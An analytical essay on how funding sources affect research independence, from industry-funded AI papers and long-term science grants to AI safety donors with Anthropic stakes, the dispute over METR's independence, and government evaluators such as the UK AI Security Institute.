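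Holman and Bruner took their real example from heart medicine. In the 1970s, according to a Zócalo Public Square article on the idea, researchers began testing drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often come before a heart attack. Some measured whether a drug steadied the heartbeat, and others whether patients lived longer. Drug companies had good reason to support the first method, and the drugs did well on it. Then a US government agency paid for a large trial that counted deaths. By 1989 the danger was clear, and researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs. The final count showed that 63 of 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

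That trial is a good argument for public money, but Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make the problem worse if it comes without further restrictions. In the example above, suppose a public funder pays for 90 more studies a year. If it rewards past output and gives all the money to the larger group, that group will run 170 studies while the group that took no company money still runs ten, and the share that find harm will fall to 42%. If it gives all the money to the group that took no company money, the share will rise to 62%.

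The levy on British gambling firms raises this issue because expert reviewers tend to favour applicants with long publication records, many of which were built with industry money. A waiting period like the one Rebecca Cassidy proposed is one remedy. A funder could address the problem more precisely by asking reviewers to judge the method before they see the applicant's name, or by paying two groups with different methods to study the same question.

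The model shows that selection can bias a field, but not how often this happens. It assumes that researchers disagree about methods and that a firm can tell which method will suit it. Both conditions seem to hold in AI evaluation. Evaluators disagree about how to test for scheming and how hard to push an AI model to find its full abilities, and a developer can see from published reports which teams tend to find less. A developer could favour those teams without bad intentions, because it could sincerely believe that the team with the mildest results was the most careful. Nothing so far suggests that developers have chosen evaluators in this way.

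### Company money in AI research

Large technology companies fund a visible but modest share of academic AI papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used funding acknowledgements to study 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022.

| Funding that authors acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
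| Some from industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Industry's share grew from under 2% before 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The typical industry-funded paper had nearly twice as many citations as one with public or nonprofit funding.

The headline figures make the gap look larger. Gnewuch and Ruas say that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of other funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. They calculated these shares by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. An h-index of 20 means that 20 papers have at least 20 citations each. Merging two identical groups of 100 papers, each with an h-index of 20, would double the number of papers but usually leave the h-index well short of 40, so the "high-impact" share would fall although no paper had changed. The industry-funded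 group is by far the smallest, so this calculation favours it, and the medians are a better guide.

Gnewuch and Ruas also call industry-funded research insular, because it cites other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. But papers with other funding, and papers with none, cited their own group at rates even further above average. Industry-funded papers' citations were also only slightly more concentrated by field, with 77% going to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for other funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones.

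None of this can show whether company money biases findings. Gnewuch and Ruas counted citations but did not record the papers' conclusions, so they could not test whether the results suited the funder. Companies may pay researchers who were already successful, or give them tools and computing power that make better papers possible. Acknowledgements also miss some funding, since authors forget to mention it and may not list free use of a model. The data stop in 2022, before frontier developers and AI safety funds began paying for much of the work most relevant here.

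Conference sponsorship is another sign of industry's interest. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, recorded 19,124 sponsorships at leading conferences from 2000 to 2024. Sponsors per event rose steeply in machine learning and computer vision between 2015 and 2024, but did not grow significantly in the theory of computation. Companies may be following subjects that were growing anyway, and sponsoring a conference is weak evidence of influence over a paper. A prestigious conference can still steer young researchers towards the fields where sponsors recruit.

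Research on the social effects of AI may be more exposed. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study in which 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Such a tie might be a past grant, and doesn't mean the company paid for the paper.

Two studies have looked at which safety topics companies work on. In one, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also identified two newer approaches that academics and nonprofits had begun to explore but that none of the 80 papers covered.

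*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compared five companies with six American universities, using 1,178 of their papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. They gave less attention to problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias. The paper also found little research on persuasive and addictive features, copyright, or the use of AI in medicine and finance.

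These patterns fit what Fabbri and colleagues found in other industries, and the neglected topics include several that could lose a developer sales or expose it to lawsuits. But both studies sorted papers by who wrote them, not who funded them, and many university authors also receive company money. Another possible explanation is innocent: a developer can fix a flaw in its own model more easily than it can study how millions of people use it. Academics may avoid the same topics because only the companies hold the data.

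A direct test for bias in AI evaluations would compare different teams' results from testing the same model for different payers. OpenAI and Epoch AI came close to providing such a test when they published very different scores for the o3 model on FrontierMath, but they may not have tested it under the same conditions. Dozens of such comparisons, with the version and the computing power held constant, would begin to show whether the payer made a difference.

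## Do longer and freer grants change what researchers choose to study?

Supporters of core funding and endowments expect researchers with secure funding to choose different questions. If the same people would do the same work on three-year grants, a $500 million endowment is an expensive way to pay for it. Economists have mostly tested this idea on professors and medical researchers, by checking whether scientists with more security take more risks or move to new topics. The evidence on think tanks and charities is thinner, and much of it comes from studies commissioned by those organizations' funders.

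### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an endowed American charity, pays leading biomedical scientists to run laboratories at their own universities. It chooses people rather than projects. In the 1990s an appointment ran for five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists the institute dropped still received money for about two more years. Scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to propose a specific project, usually came up for renewal within three to five years, and could lose their funding at once.

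Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, used this contrast to test whether security changes what scientists do:

1. They took 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s.
2. For comparison they took 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, and who worked on NIH grants.
3. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely HHMI was to have chosen that person, and gave more weight to the comparison scientists who looked like plausible appointees.
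4. They compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, so that any steady difference in ability would cancel out.

HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than the scientist's own least-cited work from before the appointment. The keywords on their papers also changed more, which suggests that they had moved to new topics.

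The change in keywords is better evidence than the flops that HHMI investigators were exploring. Azoulay and his co-authors read the flops as evidence of risk-taking, since someone who was simply a rising star should have fewer failures. But flops rose by about as much as total output. On these figures, if a comparison scientist published 100 papers, including 5 big hits and 20 flops, an HHMI investigator would publish 139, including about 10 hits and 27 flops. The share of flops would barely change, from 20% to 19%, while the share of hits would rise from 5% to 7%.

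Selection could still explain part of the result. HHMI's reviewers read nominees' plans and talked to people who knew their work, so they could spot scientists who were about to make a breakthrough. If HHMI chose such people, neither matching on past publications nor comparing changes over time would remove the bias. HHMI also wanted scientists who took risks, and such people would produce more hits and try more new topics under any funder.

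The appointments were longer and less restrictive than NIH grants, but they also brought more money and prestige. Prestige seems to matter least. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), by Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang, found that becoming an HHMI investigator gave a scientist's earlier papers only a small, short-lived boost in citations. The extra money is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a bigger laboratory can try more ideas even if its head is no bolder.

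The study gives decent evidence that the whole HHMI package changes what top scientists work on, but it can't show how much of the change comes from security. It also doesn't show whether such grants make researchers more willing to offend a powerful company, since a biologist can switch from one protein to another without doing so.

### Two kinds of money in Japan

HHMI gave secure money to people who were already successful. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, studied a much wider range of researchers in Japan, where universities gave professors' research units a modest yearly allowance regardless of performance. In the early 2000s, this block funding was roughly $25,000 a year for a typical unit. Professors could also compete for project grants.

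Wang, Lee and Walsh surveyed 1,399 professors about papers published between 2001 and 2006, and asked what share of each project's money came from each source. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the university's internal funds. They scored each paper's novelty by how rarely other papers cited the same pairs of journals. A paper that cited both surgery and economics journals would probably score highly.

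The table shows how much more or less novel the competitively funded papers were, in standard deviations of the novelty score. The figures are calculated from the regression results.

| Researcher who answered for the paper | Competitive compared with block funding |
|---|---|
| All researchers | +0.17 |
| Associate and full professors | +0.29 |
| Assistant professors | −0.16 |
| Men | +0.19 |
| Women | −0.26 |
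| At the seven leading universities | +0.43 |
| At other universities | +0.12 |

Overall, papers with competitive funding were more novel, the opposite of what Wang and his colleagues had predicted. Among assistant professors and women, papers without it were more novel. The gap between leading and other universities could easily be due to chance. The result for women is also uncertain, because women were the respondents for only about 5% of the papers, and the difference for them was not statistically significant under other definitions of competitive funding.

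Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Reviewers may accept an unusual idea from a well-known professor but not from a junior one, so juniors either propose safer work or are turned down. Or winning a grant may make juniors cautious, because they need to deliver what they promised to win the next one. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared projects that kept to their original plan with projects that changed course. The disadvantage for juniors was larger in projects that changed course, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. The researchers admit that this test rests on "perhaps heroic" assumptions.

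Another problem with the comparison is that professors may have used their small allowance for routine work and saved their ambitious ideas for grant applications. That would make competitive funding look better for senior researchers even if it made no one more creative.

The Japanese results suggest that, in research on AI companies, core funding matters most to people without a reputation. A new institute, unlike METR, would probably have to propose a familiar topic to win a project grant, and the familiar topics in AI safety are often ones the developers also work on.

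### What professors say they would do

HHMI's appointments and Japan's allowances each differ from ordinary grants in several ways. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) varied only the size and length of hypothetical grants. It asked American professors what they would do if they unexpectedly received between $100,000 and $2 million to spend on any research over two to ten years. The amount and length were randomized.

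Each of the 4,175 professors picked the two most important changes the money would allow:

| Change | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Increase speed | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% |

Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer grants and larger grants each made professors care less about speed. Larger grants also made them more likely to expand what they were already doing and less likely to try something new. Neither the size nor the length of a grant affected how many wanted to make their work more accurate.

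All of these effects were small. Funders rarely change the terms of a grant by more than 15% to 30%, and a change of that size shifted the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. In a second exercise, professors would on average give up only about $50,000 of a grant to have an extra year to spend the rest. They valued 1% more money nearly four times as much as 1% more time.

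Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant mostly affects who applies, and has much less effect on how the winners work. If so, HHMI's results owe a good deal to its choice of people, and an institute that wants bold research should worry more about whom it hires than about the length of its grants.

But these answers are predictions, and people often misjudge how security would change them. Only about 3% of the professors who received the survey completed it. Their publication and grant records were similar to those of the professors who didn't, but they may have differed in other ways. Most importantly, a university normally pays a professor's salary, and a grant pays for equipment and assistants. At an independent institute, the grant often pays the researcher's own salary, so an extra year would probably be worth more to researchers there than these professors' answers suggest.

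The finding about tenure seems to conflict with the Japanese study, in which junior researchers with secure funding did more novel work. The most likely explanation is that junior posts in Japan were more secure. Until reforms that began around 2000, assistant professors in Japan did not normally risk losing their jobs the way untenured Americans do. A long grant does little for a researcher who may be out of work before it ends. Five years of funding for an institute would likewise do little for an AI evaluator it employs on a one-year contract.

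Few people have much experience with very long grants. Of the 222,041 grants to large American universities that Myers and Tham examined, fewer than 1.5% lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million. A real experiment would also be expensive. The median grant in their data was $300,000 over three years, so giving 1,000 scientists grants of that size would cost $300 million.

### Gaps between grants

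Longer grants also leave laboratories with fewer gaps in funding, a simpler benefit that studies of creativity can miss. Wei Yang Tham and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied American laboratories that depended on a single large NIH grant. They linked university payrolls to tax and earnings records to see what happened to staff when the renewal arrived more than 30 days late.

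Staff in those laboratories were about three percentage points more likely to end up without a job in the United States, an increase of 40%. About half of the people affected seem to have left the country for good. Those who kept working in the country earned about 20% less than similar people whose funding had continued, and trainees and support staff lost the most.

These are records of jobs and pay, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or intentions. They also show who bears the risk of a short grant. A professor with tenure can wait for the next grant, but a junior researcher or engineer has to find other work, and in AI the best-paid alternative is usually a job at a developer. An institute that loses three engineers to a developer during a funding gap is less able to study that developer, even if its director never changed a research question to please anyone.

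### The Think Tank Initiative

Economists can count scientists' publications, but it is harder to say whether think tanks, which try to influence contested policies, chose a bolder question. The largest experiment in giving think tanks core funding was the Think Tank Initiative, which ran from 2008 to 2019. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) managed it, and its six funders included the Hewlett and Gates foundations and the British government.

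The programme supported 43 think tanks in 20 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to NIRAS's *External evaluation of the think tank initiative (TTI) phase two, 2014-2019* (2019). Each received between CAD 500,000 and almost CAD 2.5 million in all, mostly as core funding. Even the best-funded therefore averaged no more than about CAD 250,000 a year over ten years.

The plan was for core grants to cover 20% to 30% of each think tank's running costs, according to On Think Tanks, a website about the sector. A think tank that costs $1 million a year to run and funds itself entirely through $50,000 contracts needs 20 of them. If core funding covers a quarter of its costs, it needs only 15, so it can turn down the five that suit its own plans least. But it still depends on clients for three-quarters of its budget, and it can't risk annoying many of them.

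NIRAS, the consulting firm that evaluated the second phase, concluded that core grants gave think tanks "flexibility and space" to develop and carry out their own strategies. This supports the claim that core funding affects the choice of topics, but it is a judgement, not a count of topics before and after. NIRAS thought the programme's continuous advice to grantees strengthened the effect. As with the audit reforms in Gujarat, nobody can say how much the grants and the advice each contributed.

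It would be especially useful to know how often the think tanks refused contracts, because refusing money is the clearest sign that a researcher can afford to. But refused contracts don't appear in the accounts, so evaluators mostly have to rely on what directors tell them. They could learn more from the share of income that came from commissioned work. If the core money replaced the least useful contracts, that share should have fallen by more than it would have just from adding the grant to total income.

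The evaluation also came too early to show what happened after the funding stopped, because NIRAS finished its report in April 2019, the year the programme ended. IDRC has cited the evaluation to argue that a think tank's independence is "closely linked to financial sustainability". That is plausible, but the years after 2019 would be the best test.

The evaluators also had a stake in the findings. Young, Hauck and Engel (2013), in *Final Report of the External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative*, evaluated the first phase on behalf of two European policy research institutes, ODI and ECDPM. Both institutes depend largely on money from governments and foundations, and would gain if more funders paid for think tanks' running costs. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but readers should know about it, just as they would want to know if an AI developer had paid for a study of AI audits.

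### The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme

BUILD, a Ford Foundation programme that began in 2015, gave much larger grants. They were unrestricted, lasted five years, and came with extra support for things like financial management and staff training. From 2017 to 2021, BUILD spent $1 billion on more than 340 organisations in 33 countries, according to Philea (2023), an association of European foundations. That averages about $2.9 million each, or nearly $600,000 a year. Most recipients campaigned or worked on inequality, and research was only part of what they did.

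NIRAS also evaluated BUILD, in two stages. The second, *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025), covers organisations that received grants between 2016 and 2019. The Ford Foundation commissioned it and concluded from it that "BUILD is effective". That conclusion carries more weight with NIRAS's name attached than it would with Ford's alone.

The timing is better than for the Think Tank Initiative. Five-year grants made from 2016 to 2019 would have ended between 2021 and 2024, so by the time of the report, February 2025, the earliest recipients had had several years to adjust and the latest only a few months. But Ford often funds the same organisations for decades, and a charity that moves from a BUILD grant to another Ford grant hasn't shown that it can manage without Ford.

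The choice of recipients is an even bigger difficulty. Ford picked organisations that it wanted to strengthen and presumably thought would use the money well, so some of any that became stronger would have done so anyway. A funder can also more easily let recipients choose their topics when they already agree about what matters. An organisation that fights inequality doesn't need a contract clause to protect it from a foundation with the same aim. We would learn more from a grantee that had used BUILD money to criticise Ford or a company in which Ford held shares.

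Ford has since decided to end BUILD as a separate programme and offer flexible support across most of its grantmaking, according to Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over, but its influence isn't*. That could extend this kind of funding to far more organisations, but it could also make it easier for a future president to go back quietly to project grants, because there would be no named programme to abolish.

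### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon shares, has given up more control than Ford. She gave nonprofits $19.2 billion in unrestricted gifts over five years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *5 Things We Just Learned About MacKenzie Scott's Giving*. They come with few reporting requirements and no deadline for spending the money. Early recipients did not apply; her advisers researched them quietly, and many learned of the gift from a phone call.

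The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises foundations, studied the gifts for three years. In the first year, 277 of the more than 700 recipients it contacted replied, Fortune (2022) reported. Nearly 90% of those who replied said the gift was the largest unrestricted donation they had ever received. Almost all said they were improving existing programmes and starting new ones, and almost three-quarters listed uses such as hiring more staff.

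These accounts come from the recipients, and charities have good reason to speak well of a donor who might give again. Those that spent the money badly may also have been less likely to reply. CEP has a stake too, since it received a gift from Scott in 2021.

The final report has stronger evidence on finances, since tax filings are harder to embellish than survey answers. The Center for Effective Philanthropy compared recipients' filings with those of similar organisations that received nothing from Scott, and concluded that the gifts could bring greater financial strength. But some of the improvement is automatic, because a gift adds to a charity's reserves until the charity spends it. The comparison organisations may also have been weaker in ways that don't appear in tax filings, since Scott's advisers were looking for well-run charities.

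Critics had warned of a funding cliff, in which charities spend the gift on permanent commitments and then can't pay for them. According to Fortune (2025), CEP found no sign of this, "at least not yet", and said that understanding the full effects could take decades. That caution is justified, because whether a charity runs short depends on how it uses the gift.

Suppose a charity that spends $8 million a year receives a $5 million gift. If it hires staff and spends $1 million of the gift each year, the money runs out after five years, and the charity must then raise another $1 million a year or lay people off. That leaves it more dependent on its next donor than it was before the gift. If it keeps the money in reserve, it has enough for seven and a half months of spending and could keep operating if it lost a donor. Hiring probably helps the charity's clients more, but a reserve makes it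 more independent. A research institute that received an unexpected gift would face the same choice, and the survey answers suggest that most organisations would hire.

### Testing independence directly

None of these studies tests whether secure money makes researchers more independent of a firm they study. The science studies measured papers, citations and topics, in fields where most researchers had no company to fear. The studies of organisations relied heavily on what recipients reported, and their strongest evidence is about financial reserves. Together, the studies make it likely that secure funding lets people explore more and helps an institute keep its staff, but they do not show that the institute would publish a report that a large company wanted to stop.

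Scott's gifts could be used to test that step. Early recipients didn't apply, so they couldn't have changed their behaviour to win the money, and the date of each gift is known. A researcher could find recipients that had taken company donations and published work about those companies. People who didn't know the dates could rate how critical each publication was. If secure money produces independence, the work should become more critical after the gift, or the organisation should stop taking the donations. The sample would be small, because most of Scott's money went to charities that provide services, and few of them study companies.

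A funder of AI research could run a cleaner test by choosing 20 groups that all deserve support and randomly assigning ten of them to receive five years of core funding. The other ten would get the same total in yearly project grants. At $1 million a year for each group, the experiment would cost $100 million over five years. With 20 groups, it would probably detect only very large differences in what they chose to study.

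## Are foundations and governments independent of the AI developers?

An organisation that refuses company money needs other funders, and most of the money in AI safety comes from a few foundations, wealthy individuals and governments. Some of those donors own shares in Anthropic. Governments buy AI systems, want investment from the companies that build them, and can change direction after an election. Refusing company money protects an evaluator's independence only if its other funders don't share the companies' interests.

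### Who pays for AI safety research

Nobody publishes complete accounts for the field. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. Its author expects the total to pass $1 billion next year, as stock market listings allow shareholders in AI companies to sell their shares and donate the money.

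The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter article from 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's share at 30% to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding, or about $336 million since 2017. The share is plausible, but the dollar figure is doubtful because the article also gives $336 million as the total of Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes since 2011, and they can't both be right.

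| Payer | Source of the money | Reported size | Known tie to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | About $336 million for AI safety since 2017, probably too low | Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn and others | $150 million since 2019 | Tallinn invested in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | Many donors, partly through pooled funds | $198 million towards reducing AI risk | Depends on the donor |
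| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | $25 billion pledged in 2025, for health and AI resilience | Controls OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxes | About £66 million a year | The government has partnership agreements with developers |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but a grant from it is hard to distinguish from company money. It controls OpenAI, and when the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. An evaluator that refuses money from "AI companies" should say whether that includes the foundation.

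A research group that relies on one large funder can quickly run short of money. Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It used savings to cover its 2024 spending of $2.9 million. Nothing suggests that Redwood had displeased a donor. Charities often record a large grant in the year a donor promises it, so their reported revenue can swing like this even when funding is steady.

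Dependence also affects which groups exist. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety start-up, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He wasn't a neutral observer, as Coefficient Giving had just rejected his $1 million bid. But Coefficient Giving says it is shifting towards creating new grantees itself, by finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them. A funder that does this has more control over the topic and the researcher than one that waits for applications.

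Government science agencies offer few alternatives. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that American federal funders have little interest in alignment research, so most nonprofits turn to donors who already worry about advanced AI. These donors often have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to give money where it does the most good. The National Science Foundation ran a $10.9 million programme on AI safety, but in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

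### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tuna were among Anthropic's first investors, and Moskovitz attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 they moved their whole stake into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026).

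The size of the stake is also undisclosed. Forbes valued it at $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. The two estimates agree if Forbes based the $500 million figure on Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion. In that case, the same shares may have risen almost sixteenfold in value in little more than a year.

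Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev, reports that the round valued the company at $623 million. His own stake isn't public, and later rounds have diluted it. Even 0.1% of Anthropic would have been worth $965 million in May 2026, well above Äripäev's 2024 estimate of his entire fortune, €474 million.

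Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the holding listed for her in Anthropic's prospectus includes his share options and restricted stock. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but also found no mechanism to prevent this.

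Anthropic's founders could soon matter more than any of these donors. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion, using an earlier valuation. If each founder owned 1.5% of a company worth $965 billion, the pledge would be worth about $81 billion. Invested at a 4% payout, that would provide $3.2 billion a year. A tenth of this, $320 million, would be about as much as all Western philanthropy may now spend on AI safety.

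The founders have not named recipients, and they may prefer global health or science. They also don't have to sell shares quickly. The prospectus shows that Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. A charity waiting for money from such an account would gain if Anthropic's shares rose before the account sold them.

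Staff already give, as Transluce's accounts show, and can give more now that their shares trade publicly. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### The accusations against METR

These ties became a public dispute in September 2026, when Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies and suggested METR as one of them. Two days later Bass (2026), who writes a newsletter, posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances on X. The post drew nearly 5 million views within days. His argument runs like this:

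1. Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, which makes up most of its portfolio.
2. Good Ventures is the main funder of a whole network of AI safety groups, including those that fund METR.
3. METR therefore can't afford to harm Anthropic, because its funders would lose their money.
4. The same fortune pays for the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Its alarming stories increase the demand for evaluators and make Anthropic's models look more powerful.

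Bass concluded that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and asked Congress to investigate.

Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." That rules out personal profit, but a foundation with more money can still make more grants. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Coefficient Giving is a separate legal body, but Good Ventures pays for most of the grants it recommends. METR, which refuses company money, says that it aims for "broad and independent funders".

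Several steps in the accusation are weak, though. Protos did not check the claims, but it reported that Good Ventures' latest tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and does not mention Anthropic by name. If Good Ventures holds the stake, and the filing doesn't already include most of its value, then the $7.7 billion would be about 43% of combined assets of $17.8 billion, which is a large share but not the majority that Bass claims.

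The link to METR is weaker still. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's list of supporters. Protos' *Amazon's $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* says that both support METR but gives no amounts. Some of their money could reach METR through pooled funds. METR also benefits from recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, so it has an indirect tie to an Anthropic investor. METR doesn't publish each donor's share, so outsiders don't know the size of that tie.

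The Tarbell Center's link is much better documented. Coefficient Giving's records show two grants totalling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says donors have no control over its reporting.

The final step of the argument is hard to test. If METR reports that Anthropic's models are safe, Bass can say that METR is protecting the share price, and if it reports danger, he can say that it is spreading the alarm that makes Anthropic seem important. A testable version would be that groups with Anthropic investors among their donors judge Anthropic more leniently than they judge its rivals.

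The few relevant cases are inconclusive. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores 12 AI companies on safety practices, is funded mainly by Tallinn and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. It ranks Anthropic first, but it has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to about 1.7. The Future of Life Institute, which has Tallinn on its board, has also ranked Anthropic first in its safety index, though outside reviewers do the grading. Anthropic may deserve first place. A ranking by people with no such donors, using the same criteria, would help show whether it does.

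METR's conduct is equally hard to interpret. In October 2026 it questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Either an independent evaluator or a friendly one might well have reached that verdict. Moskovitz has also publicly criticized the company. On the day it listed, the New York Times quoted him as saying, "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." An investor who cared most about the share price would probably not have said this on that day.

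Personal ties are a stronger reason for doubt, because METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that accounting rules would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest, since auditors should not have lived with or dated the people they audit. Under those rules, METR might have to recuse itself altogether.

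Some of these ties are old. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, once shared a house with Dario Amodei, according to Protos. In 2022 that nonprofit accepted $1.25 million from the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had bought $500 million of Anthropic shares with customers' money that April. METR repaid the grant in 2024, saying that it "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

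The investments, the marriage and the shared office are well documented, but nobody has shown that a donor changed a METR finding. Such evidence would be hard to get, as it would be for the hypothetical evaluator who softens a sentence. Until someone finds it, the links are a reason for METR to disclose more and for other groups to repeat its work, but not for dismissing its results.

### Counting donors who hold the same shares

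An institute can measure how far it depends on linked donors like Transluce's in the same way economists measure market concentration, by squaring each donor's share of its budget and adding the results. If five donors each give 20%, the score is 5 × 0.20², or 0.20. If three of them draw their wealth from the same AI developer, they count as one donor giving 60%, and the score rises to 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.20², or 0.44.

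Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal, unrelated donors that would produce the same concentration.

| Donors who draw their wealth from one developer | Shares after merging them | Score | Equivalent number of equal donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.20 | 5 |
| Two | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Three | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Four | 80%, 20% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
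| All five | 100% | 1.00 | 1 |

The institute with five donors, three of them linked, therefore has about as much protection as one with just over two separate donors. A 20% cap on each donor would not have prevented this, because none of the five gives more than 20%.

Treating the three donors as one exaggerates the risk if they also have other assets. Suppose an institute has a $10 million budget, $6 million of it from the linked donors, and the developer's shares lose half their value. If the donors' whole fortunes are in those shares and they cut their giving in proportion, the institute loses $3 million. If only 40% of their wealth is in the shares, it loses $1.2 million. To know its real exposure, an institute would have to ask donors how much of their wealth depends on the companies it studies, and few donors would like being asked.

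### Governments as payers

Tax revenue doesn't depend on one company's share price, and civil servants who evaluate models don't get stock options. The UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 with £100 million and has since reported funding of about £66 million a year, can also afford a large technical staff. But the government that funds it also wants other things from the developers.

In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day they signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. That July they signed another with OpenAI, covering public services and possible investment in British data centres. The institute tests models from both companies. Nothing shows that the agreements have affected the tests, but officials who want a developer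 to build data centres in Britain have a reason to prefer that the institute's reports not criticise it.

The American institute changed more sharply. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that developers would "no longer be limited" by its standards. The government also told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones. The finding may well have been right, but it was also the one that the government, which funds CAISI, wanted.

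Governments can turn against a developer too. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift limits on their military use. A government evaluator that published a harsh report on Anthropic that month would have struggled to convince readers that politics had not influenced it.

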